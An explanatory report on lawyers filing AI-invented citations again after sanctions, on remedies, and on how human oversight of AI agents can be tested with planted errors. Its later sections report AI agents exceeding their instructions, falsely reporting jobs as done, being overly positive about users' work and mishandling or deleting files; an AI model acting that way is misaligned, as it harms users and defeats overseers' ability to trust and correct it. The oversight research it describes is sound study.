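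In its response, Gordon Rees also described an earlier Alabama decision, *Johnson v. Dunn*. The law firm in that case also had an AI policy from 2023, and its lawyers had broken it by filing unverified citations from ChatGPT. The judge released the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions and reacted well. Firms therefore know what earns leniency. In both cases, though, the policy that counted in the firm's favour had just failed to prevent the error.

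### Another order and an accusation

On 3 December 2025, Magistrate Judge Carolyn Delaney criticised citations by Gordon Rees in another case, *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*. She found that several did not support the statements next to them, and she warned counsel not to file AI-hallucinated or non-existent citations. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* notes that this was months after the firm's public embarrassment. But we can't tell from the order's date when the firm wrote the brief. If the firm wrote it before September, the new policy on checking citations could not have affected it.

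In February 2026, in *Huynh v. Redis Labs*, the opposing law firm, Bach Mili, alleged that a Gordon Rees brief contained quotations that don't exist and cited a case for the opposite of what it held. Bach Mili also alleged that the partner on the case was the same one as in *Villalovos-Gutierrez*. It didn't expressly blame AI, and lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots. No court appears to have published a ruling on these allegations, so they remain one side's claims.

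The firm's new policy could have helped even if a second incident were proven. Suppose a firm has 1,000 lawyers and each has a 0.2% chance per year of getting caught with a false citation. If a policy halves that chance, the firm still has about a 63% chance of at least one incident in the following year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A firm that large will probably look as if it hasn't learned, even if its lawyers have become twice as careful. The claim about the same partner is more telling, if true, because it would mean that someone a judge had personally warned filed bad citations again.

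### Fixing the error or changing the rule

Chris Argyris, an American organisational theorist, used the term "single-loop learning" for correcting an error without questioning the rules and assumptions that produced it. In double-loop learning, people also change those rules. He compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room is too cold but has no way to check whether its setting is right. In a 1991 essay, *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, he argued that successful professionals are often bad at double-loop learning. Because they have seldom failed, they become defensive and blame others when they do.

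Gordon Rees's response was mostly single-loop learning in this sense. The firm wrote that following its 2023 policy would have avoided the whole problem, which is true, and then told its lawyers again, in more detail, to check their citations. The new rule lets a lawyer either check the citations or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so. The second option could still let a lawyer trust a colleague as Hewitt trusted Mary Scott.

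A double-loop question would be why Preston was working alone. She had little bankruptcy experience and, she admitted, not enough time to make up for it. Someone who doesn't know a field will find it hard to notice errors in an AI system's account of it. Yet she didn't consult the firm's bankruptcy group. When Judge Hawkins asked about this, the firm said it had no formal policy on passing cases to specialists. Assigning partners to work alongside Preston changed the arrangement only for her cases.

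Civil Rights Corps' *Kjoller v. Superior Court Reply ISO Motion for Sanctions* (2026), a filing against a California prosecutors' office, alleges that the office submitted six briefs with fabricated citations over four months while saying that it had dealt with the problem internally. It also alleges that the prosecutors never identified any of their own errors, and that when caught they denied using AI and blamed human error. These are an adversary's claims and not findings, but if they are true, the office said it had fixed the problem without rechecking its own briefs, which would have been the quickest way to find out whether the fix had worked.

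## Which remedies prevent a second error?

Some remedies, such as fines, apologies and courses, work only if a lawyer remembers the lesson while rushing to meet a deadline. Others change the work itself, so that checking citations takes less effort or someone else catches a false one before the judge reads it. Changing the work looks more promising, but nearly all the evidence concerns first errors.

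### Courses and warnings

A course takes little more than an afternoon of a lawyer's time. In May 2026 Judge Stacey Neumann in Maine ordered Kelly Guagenty to take one after she filed AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Guagenty must also create "clear procedures" at her firm and send proof that she attended the course, though that proof won't show whether she checks the citations in her next brief.

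Rajan's first penalty included a one-hour course, and he repeated the error within a year. He is only one lawyer, but a course might not help if it mainly warns that chatbots invent cases, because a sanctioned lawyer has just heard that from the judge.

Most other lawyers have also heard that AI invents cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found no excuse for ignorance after so many news stories, courses, articles and warnings from judges. Calvert had written about the problem in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If lawyers already know about it, they will learn little from another warning.

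What a course teaches may matter more than whether people attend it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

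The researchers then varied the training. Some students were taught that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were taught that they must. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

On average, students followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither the order to verify nor the "Verify" prompt made a reliable difference. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt. But students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who were told only that they could check the instructions.

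None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The students started the test within minutes of their training, while a lawyer has to remember a course for years. The students also hadn't been caught making the error beforehand. Letting trainees experience a failure, as the Berlin researchers did, may work better than describing one.

Still, the result suggests that a course for sanctioned lawyers should spend less time on what chatbots do and more on how careful people come to accept a wrong answer. A court could test this by randomly assigning lawyers to one of two courses and then checking every citation in their next ten briefs.

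### Accountability

Lawyers already answer for what they sign, so more accountability can help only if they don't yet feel responsible. Students in laboratory studies often seem not to feel responsible. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a similar flight simulation made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

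*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. This difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, though the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, but it's also possible that careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

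Lawyers are probably more like the pilots, since they have professional duties and put their names on every filing. Reminding them of this takes little effort, but it may do little for someone like Hewitt, who trusted a colleague's draft. None of these experiments followed people after catching them in an error, so the results are only indirect evidence about repeat errors.

### The lawyer who had to show a lesson learned

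Courts usually let a sanctioned lawyer keep practising unless something else goes wrong. Justice Kenneth Salinger of the Massachusetts Superior Court was stricter with T. Michael Morgan of the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan. Morgan has no Massachusetts licence, so he needed the court's permission to appear in a group of lawsuits over Harvard's morgue.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined Morgan $1,000 for letting motions go out under his signature without reading them. An associate had drafted the motions with the firm's own AI platform, and eight of the nine cases they cited did not exist.

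Salinger refused permission in May 2026, in *Glenn Wilder and Others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*. Morgan had disclosed the Wyoming sanction, but he had not tried to show that he now reviewed what he signed or had taken steps to keep invented cases out of his firm's filings. Salinger called this omission "surprising" and "troubling".

The request also broke two Massachusetts rules. Morgan filed it himself instead of through a Massachusetts lawyer, and he paid $100 instead of the required $355 fee. AI didn't cause these errors, so he doesn't count as a repeat case. But a few minutes reading the rules would have prevented both, and Salinger took them as further signs that Morgan had not learned from Wyoming.

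In June, Salinger refused to reconsider. The judge saw a continuing pattern of inattention and carelessness, and an argument about lasting harm to the lawyer's career did not persuade him (Olson, 2026, *Judge denies ‘do-over’ to attorney rejected for pro hac vice admission*).

Salinger's approach has a big advantage over a fine because it takes effect before the lawyer files anything else in the case. It did the clients little harm, since they already had three other lawyers from the same firm, but it would be much harder on a client with only one lawyer. It also works only where a lawyer needs permission to appear, so Morgan remained free to practise in Florida and Kentucky.

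A lawyer could probably satisfy such a judge with a well-written letter about new procedures. The judge would do better to ask for the lawyer's last five briefs, with a copy of every cited case and the relevant passage marked. A lawyer who has been reading the cases could produce these fairly easily.

### Certificates and filing rules

Several courts now require anyone who signs a filing to promise that its citations are real. Florida's requirement took effect on 15 June 2026. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing, with or without a law licence, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties for a false representation range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

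The rule contains nothing about AI or how to check citations. Rajan could not have argued under it that a chatbot's verification counts, because the signer is responsible for the result. The promise also isn't limited to what the signer knows or believes, unlike the neighbouring promise that the document has good grounds. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot's false citation would therefore still have made a false representation. It is less clear whether a real case cited for the wrong point is "accurately cited".

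The Supreme Court of Texas has proposed broader wording. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone signing a filing would state that they had reviewed it and verified its accuracy, including that the citations, quotations and holdings (courts' decisions on points of law) are not fabricated. Judges would normally have to try lighter penalties before dismissing a case. The court expected the change to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Demir still described it as a proposal in October.

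According to Demir, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

Other courts specify who must do the checking. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that in November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, made human review mandatory for filings that use AI. This closes the gap that Rajan pointed to, though a quick skim might still pass as review. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule requiring filers to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence or risk losing the case.

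Critics say such promises add nothing. Presiding Judge Lumpkin agreed with the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* but pointed out that a lawyer's signature already certifies that the citations and quotations are correct. The Texas Lawbook made a similar case against a certificate the Fifth Circuit was considering, and warned that it could cause side disputes about AI use. The Fifth Circuit later declined to adopt the certificate, according to *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing*.

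Signing a certificate takes a few seconds per filing, and it can remind a careful lawyer to check the filing before submitting it. It also makes excuses harder. But a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it, as Morgan did, can sign a certificate the same way. Rajan's second error was in a case before a judge who already required a certificate. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas also had a rule on AI, and planned to strengthen it after seeing more unchecked filings, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. We don't know how many bad filings either court would have received without its rule.

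Researchers could use Florida court filings to test whether requiring lawyers to certify accuracy reduces repeat errors. Before a statewide rule replaced local requirements in June 2026, several of the state's judicial circuits required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, while others did not. A researcher could compare the rates of false citations in briefs from the two groups of circuits, using lawyers' names and the dates of earlier warnings to identify repeat errors. Circuits with more false citations may have been the first to adopt a requirement, so the researcher would also need briefs from before the local rules.

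### Deciding before the AI answers

Training can't make up for every flaw in a tool's design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the histories of Airbus and Boeing to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. One design change is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

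*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI in an online experiment with 199 people, who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion with an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most inclined to skip a check may benefit least.

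A later study suggests that deciding before seeing an AI's advice can make people more resistant to the advice without helping them judge whether it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

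Deciding first can also backfire when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because agreement tends to make people more confident, as Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists.

A lawyer could research the law before asking the chatbot, but that would take away most of the time it saves. A quicker remedy would change only how the lawyer checks the chatbot's answer. The software could hide what the AI says about a case until the lawyer has opened the case and written one sentence on what the court decided. If the two descriptions disagree, the lawyer knows what to recheck. This could catch a real case cited for the wrong point, which a database lookup can't do. However, a lawyer in a hurry could ask another chatbot to write the sentence.

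Neither experiment looked at people who had already been caught. They might accept the extra step more willingly than others, at least for the first few months.

### Making each source quick to open

If people skip checks because checking takes too long, making the check faster should help. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* says that AI explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. A link that opens a decision at the quoted passage could meet the first condition, and the threat of another fine may meet the second.

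If links took the lawyer in the invented example straight to the right pages and saved one of the three hours, the check would cost $500 instead of $750. The smallest fine that makes checking worthwhile would then fall from $15,000 to $10,000. That is still more than most fines, but the links also help lawyers who have never heard of anyone being fined.

The usefulness of links depends on the collection they point to. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, a free online collection of US court decisions, for 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021. About 10% were missing. Free copies also often lack the official page numbers, so a reader may have to search the whole decision for a quotation. The big commercial databases have both the missing decisions and the page numbers, but some charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, where one free site covers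 nearly all recent decisions, a tribunal could reasonably say that checking a case takes "a simple search".

A missing link can also warn readers that a cited case may be fake. The judge in *Mata* attached a copy of one invented decision, "Varghese", to his opinion. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text as a real case, with links to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image, without the links.

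They now leave invented citations unlinked and put a notice above any decision that discusses them, though both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same reference. By June 2026, only one other court had cited "Varghese", and it did so to describe the problem of invented cases. These measures seem to prevent a known false citation from coming back, but they don't help with new ones that chatbots invent.

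The main weakness of links is that people can open a source without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did. A firm could log whether its lawyers opened each case, but the log would not show whether they had read it.

### How good are automated citation checks?

Software can check every citation in a brief against a database in minutes. To measure how much it misses, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 real appeal briefs and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They chose briefs written before 2022 because AI was unlikely to have helped write them.

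The errors came in five types. Some citations led to no case, and others joined one case's name to another's reference. Some gave the wrong page, some changed a word or two in a quotation, and some misstated what the court had decided. The other 300 texts were AI-written summaries of real decisions. The researchers checked these summaries by hand, and most were wrong. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

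They tested the systems on 390 of these texts. Some systems judged a text with no outside help, while others worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, read decisions and track what they had already checked.

| System | Planted errors it found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 67% | 17% |
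| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

Search helped GPT-5 a lot. As an agent, it found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. When it missed invented cases, mismatched names or altered quotations, over a third of the misses happened because it ran out of its 30 permitted steps, often after repeating searches. Nearly a third happened because of failures such as stopping early or giving its answer in the wrong format. Newer models probably do better, and a higher step limit would help.

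The systems also flagged many correct citations as false. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Gemini, the weaker model, seems to have treated a case's absence from the database as proof that it was invented.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in real briefs, where most citations are sound. If 25 of every 100 citations are false, as in the benchmark, Claude Code finds about 16 of them and also flags about five of the 75 sound ones, or one in 15. Now take a brief with 20 citations, one of them false. At the same rates, the lawyer would get about one false alarm and would have a 63% chance of a correct one. Only about a third of the flags would then be right, instead of three quarters. GPT-5 would be more likely to catch the false citation, but would also flag around eight sound ones. (This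 is rough, because one citation can produce several flags.)

Checking one or two flagged cases is much less work than reading 20, so lawyers may be tempted to read only those. A lawyer who did would file the false citation more than a third of the time, and might feel safer than before.

The benchmark may also overstate how well the software works. The researchers created fake citations by inserting implausible details, while the ones chatbots invent look normal. Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts, and the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the GPT-5 agent found more than ten small mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, so it is useful as an extra check, even if it can't replace reading the cases. The benchmark tests only software, so we can't tell from it whether a lawyer who has been caught once would make fewer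 errors with such a tool.

### Why a second check has to be independent

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose a brief-writing service produces 100 false citations, and two checks would each miss 20% of them when used alone. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 16 of the 20 that got past the first, leaving four. But if the second check misses 80% of what the first missed, it catches only four, leaving 16. Testing the second check alone would not show this difference, because it catches 80 of the 100 in both cases.

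Two checks can miss the same error because they use the same incomplete database, or because similar models are prone to the same mistakes. Rajan's second chatbot may have had either problem. Switching to a specialist product doesn't reliably prevent a second error either. In a study cited by UNC Law Library, legal research tools that draw on a database gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

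Demir's experiment gives an idea of how much two AI systems' errors overlap. The models had to choose which of several holdings a court had cited a case for, or answer that none fitted. Demir had removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. The six text-writing models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, depending on the model. In one question, all six chose the same wrong holding.

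Demir then added a different type of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. When Demir accepted the best text-writing model's answer only if the second model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half. The second model had therefore made the same wrong choice in about half of the first model's errors. If the second check in the example missed half of what the first missed, ten false citations would remain, which is an improvement but still well above four. This method also sends more questions to a person, including some that the first model had answered correctly.

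A second checker can also lose its independence by seeing the first one's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) studied how language models treat assurances from another program. The researchers gave models short pieces of computer code to check for security holes, along with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely said that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others falsely said that one was missing. The models could tell that these notes were wrong by reading the code. The researchers compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations.

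False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances did more harm. One model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances, and some other models lost up to 19 percentage points. Two of the first four models were not misled, but they tended to call nearly everything vulnerable anyway. In a further test of seven new models, false assurances again shifted verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did.

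Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The instruction that had looked best failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. They had more success making the model check each of the tool's claims in a separate step, then showing it which ones had turned out to be false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

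A draft labeled "all citations verified" contains the same kind of assurance the study examined, though the study used code and didn't test one chatbot checking another's case law citations. It would be safer to give the second checker only the citations and the sentences they support, without the first checker's conclusions.

People who check for errors also need to work separately. In Skitka's flight simulation, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Both members watched the same screen and received the same instructions from the aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. People also often put in less effort when they share a task. In one experiment the report mentions, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes of light as people working alone.

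A second lawyer who signs after a glance at the first lawyer's work is in much the same position as the co-pilot. To add much to the check, the second lawyer would have to open the cases separately, without knowing which ones the first had approved. In the invented example, this doubles the cost of the check to $1,500 per brief, so firms may want to reserve it for important filings or for lawyers recently caught making such an error.

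### A check that nobody can skip

All of these remedies depend on someone choosing to use them. A court could remove that choice by having its electronic filing system look up every citation before accepting a brief. The check would run however busy the lawyer was, and it wouldn't depend on the lawyer remembering a course or feeling accountable. It would stop many repeat errors even if the lawyer had learned nothing from the first.

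Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. Every agent in Liu and colleagues' benchmark except the smallest detected more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. But the system could not reject every case it can't find. If a tenth of real citations are missing from the free collection, a sound brief with 20 citations would contain two that looked invented. The system could instead ask for a copy of each missing case, which should come straight from a recognised database because the lawyers in *Mata* handed in copies that ChatGPT had written.

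Courts would have to pay for the system and deal with false alarms, and unrepresented people without access to a commercial database would need help. Lawyers might also rely on the system and check even less themselves. If it reported only that a case doesn't exist, some lawyers would do what Sethi did with "Eduardo" and swap in a real case with a similar name. The brief would then pass even though its argument still had no support. To prevent this, someone would have to read the replacement cases, and a court could assign a clerk to do so for every brief that failed the first lookup.

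A court could run such a system silently for a year before letting it block anything, and record what it finds. The court would then know how many lawyers file invented cases, including those nobody else catches, and how many do so again after a warning.

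## How should oversight of AI systems be built if overseers do not reliably learn?

Governments often defend the use of an algorithm by promising that a person will review its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for such review and argued that these policies rely on abilities people have not shown. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having an official rubber-stamp each one. Others let officials override the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

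Green's evidence mostly suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which pushed up detention rates. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which many policies ask for, can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. In at least one exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors.

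Green argues that requiring review does harm if the review doesn't work. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and it moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the frontline staff who failed to correct it. Green would have agencies improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only with frequent overrides. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, agencies would also have to publish evidence that their planned oversight works and win public approval.

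Later writers tend to accept that overseers are unreliable and ask how to make them more reliable. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues for institutions built around this distrust. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things overseers need: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. These are frameworks, not experiments, so they describe what effective oversight would require but not how often anyone achieves it.

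### What people approve

An AI agent may ask its user to approve each step of a task, such as editing a file, running a command or sending an email. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently able to refuse when they have something worth reading.

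In a better test from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated check. Even so, the gap is very large. The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so having them review commands after the check would have caught about 5% of what it missed.

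Anthropic calls the habit of approving without looking "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and developers report having it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 48% of the survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, though some of them are probably wrong. In the same survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default, but 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

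Experience with agents also changes how people supervise them. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows as they use it more, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This may be a better use of their attention than approving each action. However, an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone can stop it.

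*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. A weakness in the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Even a user who read every such request carefully could have approved the wrong one.

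### Do people check more after an agent fails?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automated test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the test but broke a task requirement, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code closely or trying the right example.

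Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success can undo the effect of a failure, an overseer who has just been notified of an error will be careful for only a few minutes. However, the 11 tasks came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The result seems to contradict the Berlin experiment, in which one early failure kept students careful for two hours. This may be because the Berlin students met the same kind of failure again, while these programmers first met an obvious failure and then one with no obvious signs.

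People who experience an AI failure outside the laboratory may become less concerned about it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users examples of agents misbehaving, such as exceeding their instructions or falsely reporting that a job was done. People who had experienced a given failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. They were also almost 0.9 points more willing to delegate again.

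This could mean that people get used to failures, or that they learn how to handle them. Some had clearly changed how they work. One began reading the agent's code changes instead of its summary of them. But the most common long-term remedy was to give the agent better instructions, which doesn't check its work. The study included only people who still use agents, so it missed anyone who had given up on them after a disaster. It also relied on what people said they did. Nobody seems to have logged how users check a real agent's work before and after the agent does them serious harm.

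### The case that overseers do improve

Some of the best evidence that overseers can learn comes from the same programming experiment. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

Participants' checks improved within a single session, as they should if people are learning to verify. In both halves, participants did some checking of their own on just over 90% of the tasks with a silent defect. In the second half, however, more of their checks tested something the task required, and they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%.

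Every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that might not last through a month of ordinary work. Participants still missed about half the defects in the second round. They also still rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 79% of the tasks where they had missed a defect.

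The kind of experience an overseer has also matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the Allegheny County case, where the people who caught the tool's errors knew child welfare work. An organisation would therefore do better to choose reviewers who could do the task themselves than those who have used agents for years.

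The optimists have a reasonable case, provided someone tells overseers soon after they miss an error. But in ordinary work, an overseer who approves a silent error is usually not told.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A lawyer who files an AI-written brief and a reviewer who approves an agent's request both take responsibility for work they didn't do. Skipping the check saves them time, and they usually get away with it. They also rely on something else in place of the check, as Paul relied on his paralegal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

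However, anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and the opponent in a lawsuit has a good reason to check. Many agent actions are harder to check, and no opponent stands to gain by pointing out a mistake. For example, whether deleting a folder is a mistake depends on what the user wanted and what else needs the folder, and there may be no public record to settle it. Mittal and colleagues also found that the kinds of failure people rated as most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice. Repeat errors could therefore be more common among people who oversee agents than among lawyers, and leave much less evidence.

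People may also catch an AI agent's errors too late to prevent harm. A judge who spots a false citation can usually strike the brief before it affects the ruling, but an agent may have already sent the email or wiped the database by the time anyone checks.

Other differences favour agents. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed the fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft, but that the uncorrected draft was filed by mistake. An agent system can prevent such mix-ups by running only the exact action that the reviewer approved. Reviewers can also get feedback far more often than lawyers, because they make hundreds of decisions a day, while a lawyer files a few briefs a month. An organisation can also often change its own agent, which a judge can't do with ChatGPT.

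### Planted errors, and how many it takes

Airport security software gives screeners feedback that their ordinary work rarely provides. It inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. An organisation could do the same with AI agents by occasionally showing a reviewer a harmful action that the system will never carry out. Anthropic's experiment used simulated actions in this way, changing only the text on the testers' screens, but it gave the testers no feedback.

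Suppose a reviewer checks 200 agent actions a day, five days a week, and 1% of the actions are wrong. That makes about ten errors a week. If the reviewer misses 30% of them, they catch about seven and miss about three. The employer sees only the seven, so it can't tell whether the reviewer caught seven of seven, seven of ten or seven of 20.

Now the employer adds ten planted errors a week. The reviewer then faces about 20 errors in 1,010 actions, and the employer knows how many of the planted ones got through. The table shows how precisely the employer can estimate the miss rate if the reviewer misses 30% of the planted errors. The last column gives the range of true miss rates consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

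| Planted errors | Weeks, at ten a week | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11% to 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 22% to 40% |
| 320 | 32 | 25% to 35% |

The employer learns almost nothing from one week of results, but about 100 planted errors are enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who misses half of them or one who misses a tenth. To show that a reviewer has learned, the employer needs more. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 15% after a notice requires about 120 planted errors before the notice and 120 after it, which takes 24 weeks at 10 a week or 12 weeks at 20.

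An employer can learn whether its oversight works much faster than it can learn which reviewers miss too many errors. If twenty reviewers each check work containing ten planted errors in a week, the employer gets 200 results. That is enough to estimate the team's average miss rate to within about six percentage points, assuming the reviewers are roughly alike.

Planting errors gives reviewers only 1% more actions to check, and errors that turn up twice as often should be a little easier to notice. But someone has to write convincing errors and keep them up to date. If the planted errors look artificial, reviewers will learn to spot planted errors rather than real ones. If they are all of one kind, reviewers may learn to catch only that kind, as the Berlin students did. Planting errors often can also make reviewers reject more good actions.

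Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors with feedback keep agent reviewers careful for months. Even if planted errors taught reviewers nothing, they would supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing in European law as well. The EU instead adopted an awareness clause, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the problems with enforcing it. The share of planted errors that reviewers miss would be easier to check than compliance with that clause.

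### Keeping a record of repeat errors

People are poor at recalling what agents get wrong. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to describe a time an agent had failed them, only 36 gave a specific case of the kind the study covered. Nobody mentioned an agent being too positive about the user's work, but when the researchers described that failure, 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it.

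A useful log would record the kind of error, when the reviewer was told about it, and how the reviewer handled the next few errors of that kind, real or planted. Court records mostly lack this information. The log should also identify the agent and its version. If one reviewer keeps approving an error that colleagues catch, that reviewer may need training or a lighter workload. If everyone approves it, the request probably doesn't show what a reviewer needs to see.

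Employers would have to avoid ranking reviewers on small samples. Suppose 20 reviewers all have a true miss rate of 30%, and each meets 50 planted errors. By luck alone, the worst reviewer will typically miss around 42% of them and the best around 18%. A manager who disciplined the worst scorer would be punishing bad luck, and that reviewer's score would probably improve next time whatever the manager did.

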